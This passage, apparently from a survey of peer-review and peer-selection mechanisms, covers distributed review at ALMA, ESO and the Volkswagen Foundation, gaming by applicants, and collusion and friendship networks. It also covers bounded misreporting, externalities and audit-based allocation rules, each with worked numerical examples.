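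Close agreement between panels and applicant reviewers would not prove that their decisions are good, because both groups could make the same mistake. At ALMA, first-time applicants rank lowest under both panels and distributed review. Their proposals may be weaker, or experienced astronomers on panels and in the wider community may undervalue unfamiliar approaches. Comparing the two systems can't show which explanation is right. Carpenter and Corvillón did not try to measure which system led to better science.

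The Volkswagen trial could eventually provide some evidence, because the foundation committed to funding the projects chosen by both routes, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. Seven projects won only through the applicants and eight only through the panel, so a later comparison of the two groups would be fair. But the groups are so small that one spectacular success in either could decide the result.

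### Did applicants mark down their rivals?

| Scheme | Can reviewers affect their own result? | Main safeguards | Evidence on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | Declared conflicts, staff who read the reviews | Participants were at most mildly concerned |
| ESO, 2018 | No, only the panel's verdict counted | For 60 reviewers, no proposals for their own telescope | None possible, since lying brought no gain |
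| ESO, since 2022 | Yes | Anonymity, declared conflicts, little overlap between sets | Grades resemble those of panel members |
| ALMA | Yes | Anonymity, declared conflicts, ten rankings per proposal | Agreement matches that of panel members before discussion |
| Volkswagen Foundation | Yes | Anonymity, declared conflicts, trimmed mean | Evaluators looked and found none |

Before its trial, the Volkswagen Foundation worried about gaming and theft of ideas, as Denecke (2025) noted in *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review*. Stafford says the evaluators detected no strategic scoring and saw reviewers give rivals the highest marks. He thinks that to cheat successfully, an applicant must be willing to cheat, have an incentive, and know enough to tell which scores to change. The incentive existed, but he thinks most applicants acted in good faith and none knew enough to benefit from cheating.

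The trimmed mean reduces the incentive to mark down rivals without removing it. Suppose a rival's ten marks are 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the funder drops the highest and the lowest. Both the plain average and the trimmed mean are 7.5. If a reviewer who thinks the proposal deserves an 8 gives it a 1 instead, the plain average falls to 6.8 and the trimmed mean to 7.25. The funder drops the 1, but now counts a 6 that it would otherwise have dropped.

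High marks for some rivals don't rule out low marks for others, and careful lying would be hard to detect. ALMA's much larger sample allows a rough test. If one reviewer in twenty had reversed their whole ranking, agreement between reviewers would have fallen from about 56.5 to 55.3 percent, a drop that could be detected in a sample that large. But if one in ten had only moved the best rival to the bottom, agreement would have fallen by about half a point, which is within the normal variation from year to year. The match with panel members is therefore good evidence against widespread sabotage, but not against occasional lies of this kind.

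Judging by the spread of rankings at ALMA, a proposal in the top tenth would drop to about the 30th percentile if one reviewer lied and ranked it last instead of first. ALMA accepts only about one proposal in seven, so the proposal would probably be rejected. The liar would gain one place among some 1,600 proposals, or effectively a little more, because each region has its own share of the observing time. The students who undercounted envelopes in the laboratory could mark down all their rivals for the bonus, but an ALMA reviewer sees only ten rivals and doesn't know which of them are near the cut-off, so the incentive to lie is weak even though the rule isn't impartial.

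The incentive to cheat was stronger in the Volkswagen trial. Each proposal had more than two applicants on average, who together reviewed about ten of the 139 proposals competing with theirs for ten places. The parallel panel offered a second chance of funding, which may have made cheating less tempting than in a call that relied on applicants' reviews alone.

An impartial rule would also give the two organisations very different guarantees. With k winners and m reviews per applicant, the credible subset mechanism guarantees at least k/(k + m) of the score that ordinary counting would achieve. ALMA accepts about 250 proposals a year and each team reviews ten, so it could rule out lying by individual teams and still be sure of about 96 percent of that score. The Volkswagen Foundation, with ten winners and about ten reviews per team, could be sure of only half.

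## Friends, collusion and outside checks

The impartial rules described so far stop applicants from improving their own chances, but not from helping friends or trading favours. They also do not use checks on what applicants say.

### Why no useful rule withstands collusion

Suppose some agents agree on their reports in advance to raise the total chance that one of them wins, perhaps because they plan to share the prize. A mechanism is coalition-proof if no group can ever gain this way. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that only constant mechanisms, which ignore every report, are coalition-proof. The proof needs only single agents and pairs:

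1. No agent can gain alone, so q_i doesn't change with agent i's own report.
2. No pair can gain together, so q_i + q_j doesn't change with either agent's report. If it did, the two would always send whichever reports made it largest.
3. Now let agent j alone change its report. The sum q_i + q_j stays the same by step 2 and q_j by step 1, so q_i stays the same too.

This holds for any two agents, so no agent's report affects anyone's chance. Lotteries and withholding don't help, because the proof doesn't depend on what the chances add up to.

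Collusion can reduce the funder's payoff under the rule without lotteries that gave it 0.62 in the line of four applicants. Suppose applicants 1 and 2 promise to call each other's proposals strong. Applicant 2 previously needed favourable reports from both neighbours and now needs only applicant 3's, so its chance of funding rises from 34 to 50 percent. Applicant 1's chance rises from 17 to 33 percent. The funder's payoff falls to 0.30 because the funder now knows nothing about applicant 1's proposal and has only one useful report on applicant 2's.

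Two applicants can gain from agreeing to praise each other even if they don't share the grant. Under an impartial rule, praising the other doesn't reduce an applicant's own chance of winning. A jury prevents this exchange because jurors can't win and candidates have no say in who does. But a candidate could still promise a juror a share of the money or a favour in next year's call.

A funder can make collusion difficult, but no rule that uses the reports can remove the temptation. If 1,000 applicants each review five randomly chosen proposals, a ring of ten writes 50 reviews, of which fewer than one on average is of another member's proposal. If the twelve coral groups each review five others at random, a ring of three writes 15 reviews, of which between two and three on average are of other members' proposals. One remedy suggested for the NSF's design is never to let two applicants review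 each other. This prevents direct swaps, but three applicants can still help one another in a circle, each reviewing the next.

### Friends and enemies

Friends may help each other without any agreement, as relatives did in Amravati even when no grant was at stake. Niemeyer and Preusser handle nepotism with a stricter rule that prevents an agent's report from affecting the agent's own chance of selection or a friend's. Each agent's chance can then depend only on reports from other people who are not their friends.

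Barring applicants from affecting whether a friend wins goes further than the usual conflict-of-interest policy. A funder that only bars reviewers from assessing their collaborators' proposals still lets them help a collaborator by marking down the collaborator's rivals, which the stricter rule prevents. The stricter rule also wastes more information. If applicants 2 and 3 in the line are friends, neither's report on the other can be used, so every proposal has only one usable report. The highest value any rule can reach then falls from 0.69 to 0.56. A jury of applicants 2 and 4 is worth 0.45 instead of 0.50, because applicant 2 may no longer affect whether applicant 3 wins.

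The principal must also know who is friends with whom. If any two agents might be friends and the principal can't tell which pairs are, the stricter rule allows only constant mechanisms, just as collusion does.

*Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies favouritism in more detail. A principal wants to give a grant to someone needy. Every agent knows exactly who is needy, but the principal doesn't. The network represents feelings rather than knowledge, and any two agents are friends, enemies or impartial. Agents care first about their own chance of winning. If that is the same either way, they want their friends to win and their enemies to lose, whether or not those people are needy. An efficient rule always picks a needy agent if there is one, and the rule must also make honesty a dominant strategy.

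If the principal knows the network, such rules exist under fairly simple conditions. One is that every two agents have somebody who is impartial to both. For example, a village might have three families whose members like their own relatives and are indifferent to everybody else. A villager is eligible only if everyone in the other two families calls them needy. An eligible villager's chance of being chosen is 1 divided by the number of people who look needy when the principal ignores reports from that villager's own family. Since nobody's report affects their own family's chances, nobody has a reason to lie.

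An efficient rule also exists when at least four agents are all friends with one another. The principal names one agent in advance to receive the grant if nobody else does, and the others are judged by their friends. A report can then only move the chance of winning from one of the reporter's friends to another, so their total chance never changes. The same method can work with enemies.

Many networks of feelings are balanced, meaning that a friend's friend is a friend, an enemy's enemy is a friend and an enemy's friend is an enemy. For balanced networks of four or more agents that the principal knows, Bloch and colleagues prove that an efficient honest rule exists if and only if all the agents are friends or there are at least three blocs that are impartial to one another. So no such rule exists for a village split into two hostile factions, or for a village of two families that are indifferent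 to each other.

No efficient honest rule exists if the principal doesn't know the network and there are at least four agents. The proof for four agents compares two situations. In X, only agent 1 is needy, agents 1 and 2 are enemies, and all other pairs are impartial. In Y, only agent 4 is needy, and only agents 3 and 4 are enemies.

| Agents who report X | Agents who report Y | Winner | Reason |
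|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1 | Only agent 1 is needy |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | Agent 1 can't change its own chance |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | Agent 2 can't gain by hurting its enemy |
| None | All | 4 | Only agent 4 is needy |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | Agent 4 can't change its own chance |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 4 | Agent 3 can't gain by hurting its enemy |

The third and last rows contain the same reports but require different winners.

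The principal can still do better than a random draw by asking about friendships as well as need. It can draw one agent, who can't win, and choose the winner from that agent's friends, giving priority to those the agent reports as needy. An agent with two friends is happy for either to win, so they have no reason to hide which one is needy. If each agent is needy with probability 0.3, the winner is needy 51 percent of the time when the drawn agent has two friends, and 30 percent of the time when they have one. The principal can also draw two agents and let the others vote between them. This never does better than 51 percent, but it does better than a random draw in every balanced network.

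These results assume that people like all their friends equally and know for certain who is needy. Villagers may well prefer a brother to a cousin, and then the rule for groups of friends gives them a reason to lie. The efficient rules are also fragile, since a single mistaken report of "not needy" can disqualify someone.

### Who can compare whom

Applicants usually know only some of the others. In *Friend-based Ranking* (2018, published 2022), Bloch and Olckers ask when a principal can recover a ranking of everyone by need or ability from what friends report about one another. Each agent observes without error which of any two friends ranks higher and how they themselves compare with each friend, and can report these comparisons. Agents care only about their own rank. Bloch and Olckers require honesty to be a best reply whatever the agents' true ranks, as long as the others are honest.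 This is weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, which can't deliver an accurate ranking even with only three agents who are all friends with one another.

A rule can use everything the friends know without giving anyone a reason to lie if and only if every two friends have another friend in common. To see why the common friend is needed, suppose only Ana and Ben can compare Ana with Ben, and everyone else ranks above both. If Ana is truly lower and both say so, she comes last. If she lies, she must still come last, or she would gain by lying. Likewise, if Ben is truly lower and lies, he must still come last. But the principal gets the same reports in both cases, with each claiming to be above the other, and it can't put both of them last.

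A mutual friend can settle whether Ana or Ben ranks higher. When at least three people can compare them, the principal ignores anyone who contradicts all the others. When only one mutual friend can compare two applicants, a lie may create a contradiction with other reports, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. The principal can then identify the liar and rank them last. If the lie creates no contradiction, it doesn't change the liar's own rank.

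Two colluding agents can defeat this rule. Suppose the true ranking of three friends, from best to worst, is 3, 2, 1. If agents 1 and 2 both report 2, 1, 3 instead, they outvote agent 3 and each moves up a place. Bloch and Olckers prove that no accurate rule for three mutual friends can prevent this kind of deal.

A principal can get a complete ranking even if some people don't know each other. For an odd number of people, the suitable network with the fewest friendships is a windmill, in which one person knows everyone and the rest form pairs who know each other. Seven people need nine of the 21 possible friendships, but the person in the middle has to make most of the comparisons.

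In 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, friends could compare 37 percent of all pairs of households on average, or 27 percent if the principal used only friendships between people who shared another friend. In 633 Indonesian neighbourhoods, which were much smaller and more tightly knit, the figures were 70 and 63 percent. But these figures cover only the largest connected group in each place, which in Indonesia contained about half the households on average.

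The number of friendships is a poor guide to how much a principal can learn. An Indian and an Indonesian community of similar size both had 12 percent of all possible friendships, yet friends could compare 62 percent of pairs in the Indian community and only 33 percent in the Indonesian one. The Indonesian community consisted of tight groups with few links between them, so people mostly repeated one another's information. In a group of seven mutual friends, for example, members make 105 comparisons of their friends, but these cover only 21 different pairs.

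If few friends have friends in common, the principal can divide the applicants into two groups, such as men and women, have each group rank the other, and merge the two lists arbitrarily. A principal with only one grant has an easier task because it can tie many people for last. For example, if Ana and Ben contradict each other, neither gets the grant.

Errors make such punishments harder to justify. In *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice*, Bloch and Olckers (2021) assume that people can misjudge their friends. Two honest neighbours may therefore disagree, so a contradiction no longer proves that somebody lied. The paper also aims to select a group of recipients instead of ranking everyone. Olckers and Walsh find that people often make errors in peer evaluations and conclude that rules which tolerate errors are more likely to succeed.

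### When people can lie only a little

In *Self-Ratings and Peer Review*, Baumann (2018) assumes that agents can exaggerate by at most a fixed amount, perhaps because they must support their statements with evidence. Each agent knows its own value and its neighbours' values. It sends the principal an application about itself and a reference for each neighbour. The prize goes to the agent with the best application. If several tie, it goes to the one whose worst reference is best.

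Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and every score an agent reports must be within 20 points of the truth. The true scores are 90 for A, 85 for B and 60 for C. A and B both claim 100, while C can't claim more than 80. The others can't score A below 70, but A can give B 65, so A wins. The principal finds the best agent even though everybody lies as much as possible. Baumann shows that the best agent wins in every equilibrium if all the agents know one another.

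The rule depends on everyone facing the same limit. If B could understate A's score by 30 points, A's worst reference would be 60 and B would win. Problems also arise when agents know only some of the others. Two leading agents may both claim the maximum and depend on references from neighbours who can't win and don't care what they write. Baumann shows that an extended version of the rule works in more networks if people lie only when lying helps them. These include the windmill and the star. In a star, one agent knows everybody and the others know only that agent. Adding links to a star can make the rule fail, even though agents then know more about one another.

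### When everyone gains from a better choice

Colleagues may benefit when the most capable person gets a promotion, and a village may attract more aid if earlier aid went to the right households. In *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, Makihara (September 2026) asks how far such shared interests can replace payments. Each agent knows its own value and those of its neighbours in a network, and the principal wants to give the good to the agent with the highest value. Agent i gets its value v_i if it wins and α_i · v_j if agent j wins instead, where α_i, between 0 and 1, measures how much agent i benefits from others' success.

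With two agents who know each other's values, each names the better candidate. If they agree, that agent gets the good. If each names the other, nobody gets it. If each names itself, agent i gets the good with probability

β_i = α_i(1 − α_j) / (1 − α_i α_j),

and agent j with the corresponding β_j. The principal withholds the good the rest of the time. When α is one half for both agents, each gets it with probability one third.

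Suppose agent 1 is worth 0.9 and agent 2 is worth 0.6. The table shows their payoffs under this rule.

| Agent 1 names | Agent 2 names | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Itself | Itself | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Agent 2 | Itself | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 1 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 does better by naming itself, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can work this out, so it prefers conceding, which gives it 0.45, to contesting, which gives it 0.35. In general, if the rival claims to be better, an agent gains β_i(v_i − v_j) by contesting instead of conceding, which is positive exactly when the agent really is better.

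In a larger group, the principal applies the same test to two agents who know everyone, whom Makihara calls central agents. If they name the same third person, that person gets the good. If one names itself and the other names a third person, the third person gets the good with a probability just high enough for the other central agent to prefer this to supporting the false claim. For example, if giving the good to the false claimant is worth 0.6 and giving it to the third person is worth 0.9, that probability is slightly above two thirds. The false claimant gets nothing and would do better by agreeing, since the third person would then get the good for certain.

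The conditions on the network depend on how much the principal wants to guarantee:

| What the principal requires | Networks in which it is possible |
|---|---|
| The best agent wins in every equilibrium, whatever agents believe about one another | At least two agents know everyone |
| The same, but agents never completely rule out any possibility | One agent who knows everyone is enough |
| Honesty is an equilibrium, though there may be bad ones too | Every agent knows at least one other |

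For the last row, the principal can withhold the good whenever two reports about the same person differ. This fails if somebody is isolated, because that person can exaggerate without contradiction. It also leaves bad equilibria. If everybody names the same wrong person, nobody wants to object, because one dissenting report would stop anybody from getting the good.

Such mistakes can happen even when one central agent knows everyone. Suppose that agent 1 is the central agent, agent 2 is the best candidate, and agent 2 doesn't know agent 4. Agent 2 may believe that agent 4 is better still and will win whatever agent 2 says. It then has no reason to correct a false report that ranks agent 1 above agent 2, and agent 1 may win. Agent 2 does have a reason to correct the report if it must allow some chance that its own report matters.

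If there aren't two central agents, the principal can find the largest group in which two members know everyone else, and give the good to the best person there. If that group has nine of twelve applicants, the winner ranks fourth or better overall. In the line of four applicants, the largest such group has only two members, so the rule guarantees only that the worst applicant doesn't win.

Makihara's rule needs little information about most agents. In a village, the principal might rely on the village head and a health worker, and would need to know only how much those two care about aid reaching the neediest household. But the principal must get this right. If agent 2's α in the example is really 0.2, agent 2 gets 0.26 from contesting and 0.18 from conceding, so both agents claim to be best and the good goes to nobody a third of the time.

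The theory holds as long as every α is above 0, but the incentives become tiny when α is small. If α is 0.01 for both agents, the weaker one loses only 0.003 by contesting, and in a contest nobody gets the good 98 percent of the time. Rivals for a research grant are probably closer to this case than colleagues who will share a bonus if their project succeeds.

### Audits, penalties and outside evidence

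A principal that can check claims has another substitute for payments. Pereyra and Silva point out in *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (2020) that the problem would be easy if checks were free and perfect and the principal could take back the whole good. The principal could ask everyone for their value, give the good to whoever reported the highest, and take it back if the report was false. The research therefore concentrates on checks that are expensive, weak or unreliable.

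When checks are expensive, the best rule is Ben-Porath and colleagues', which uses a favoured agent and a cut-off. The favoured agent gets the good without a check unless somebody else claims a value above the cut-off. In that case the principal checks the highest claim, after allowing for differences in the cost of checking, and gives that agent the good if the claim is true. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a check exposes any false claim and the favoured agent can't stop anyone else from passing the cut-off.

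The cut-off t* balances the cost of a check, c, against what the principal might learn. If all the agents' values follow the same distribution, it satisfies

E[max(t, t*)] = E[t] + c,

a definition that *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) also uses. Suppose there are two agents whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The cut-off is 0.4, and the rule is worth 0.61 on average. Choosing blindly is worth 0.50, always checking the higher claim 0.59, and free perfect knowledge 0.67.

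In a 2017 paper, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study a principal who learns the truth only after awarding the good and can impose only a limited penalty for a false claim. If a funder can recover at most 30 percent of a grant, for example, a weak applicant who poses as a strong one keeps at least 70 percent of the prize. To keep weak applicants honest, the funder must therefore give them at least 70 percent of a strong applicant's chance of winning. With many applicants, the best rule puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds some of those below it, and draws the winner by lot. With few applicants, the one with the highest claim wins, but the principal limits how high or low claims can go.

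The principal may also have free evidence of its own. *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2019) studies a principal that decides for or against a single agent, who always wants a favourable decision. The principal privately sees a signal related to what the agent knows. Under the best rule, a good enough signal guarantees a favourable decision. Otherwise the principal refuses the agent unless the agent appeals, and it checks every appeal. A ministry could use its asset formula in this way, paying households that look poor enough and visiting those that appeal. The ministry would lose nothing by publishing each household's score. This is unusual, because a principal can often gain by keeping its evidence secret when that evidence is correlated with what agents know.

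Pereyra and Silva consider evidence that is free but unreliable, such as an exam score. In their example, half the students are talented, and good universities have room for half of all students. If the highest scores win, 75 percent of talented students get a place at a good university. The principal can do better by letting students choose between two tracks before the exam:

| Track | Good university | Ordinary university | No place |
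|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Score above 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.36 | Below 0.15 |
| Safe | Score above 0.64 | Any lower score | Never |

Talented students expect high scores and choose the ambitious track. Their chance of a place at a good university rises to 87 percent, but 2 percent of them get no place, even though ordinary universities have room. The choice of track is useful because the places differ in quality. Pereyra and Silva find that if all places are alike, whoever allocates them should choose the applicants with the highest scores. A funder that offers identical grants would therefore gain nothing from such tracks.

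In most of this work, including the models of audits and penalties above, agents report only about themselves. A principal can combine peer reports with audits or penalties by using an impartial rule to pick the favoured agent based on the others' reports, then applying the same cut-off to challengers whoever the favourite is. Honesty remains a dominant strategy because an agent's report about its rivals can't make it the favourite, and its chance as a challenger doesn't depend on which rival is the favourite.

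This combination is probably not the best one. The cut-off should be higher for a favourite whom the neighbours praise highly than for one they barely recommend. But if the cut-off rose with the praise, a challenger could lower it by giving the favourite a poor report. The best way to combine audits with peer reports remains largely unexplored.
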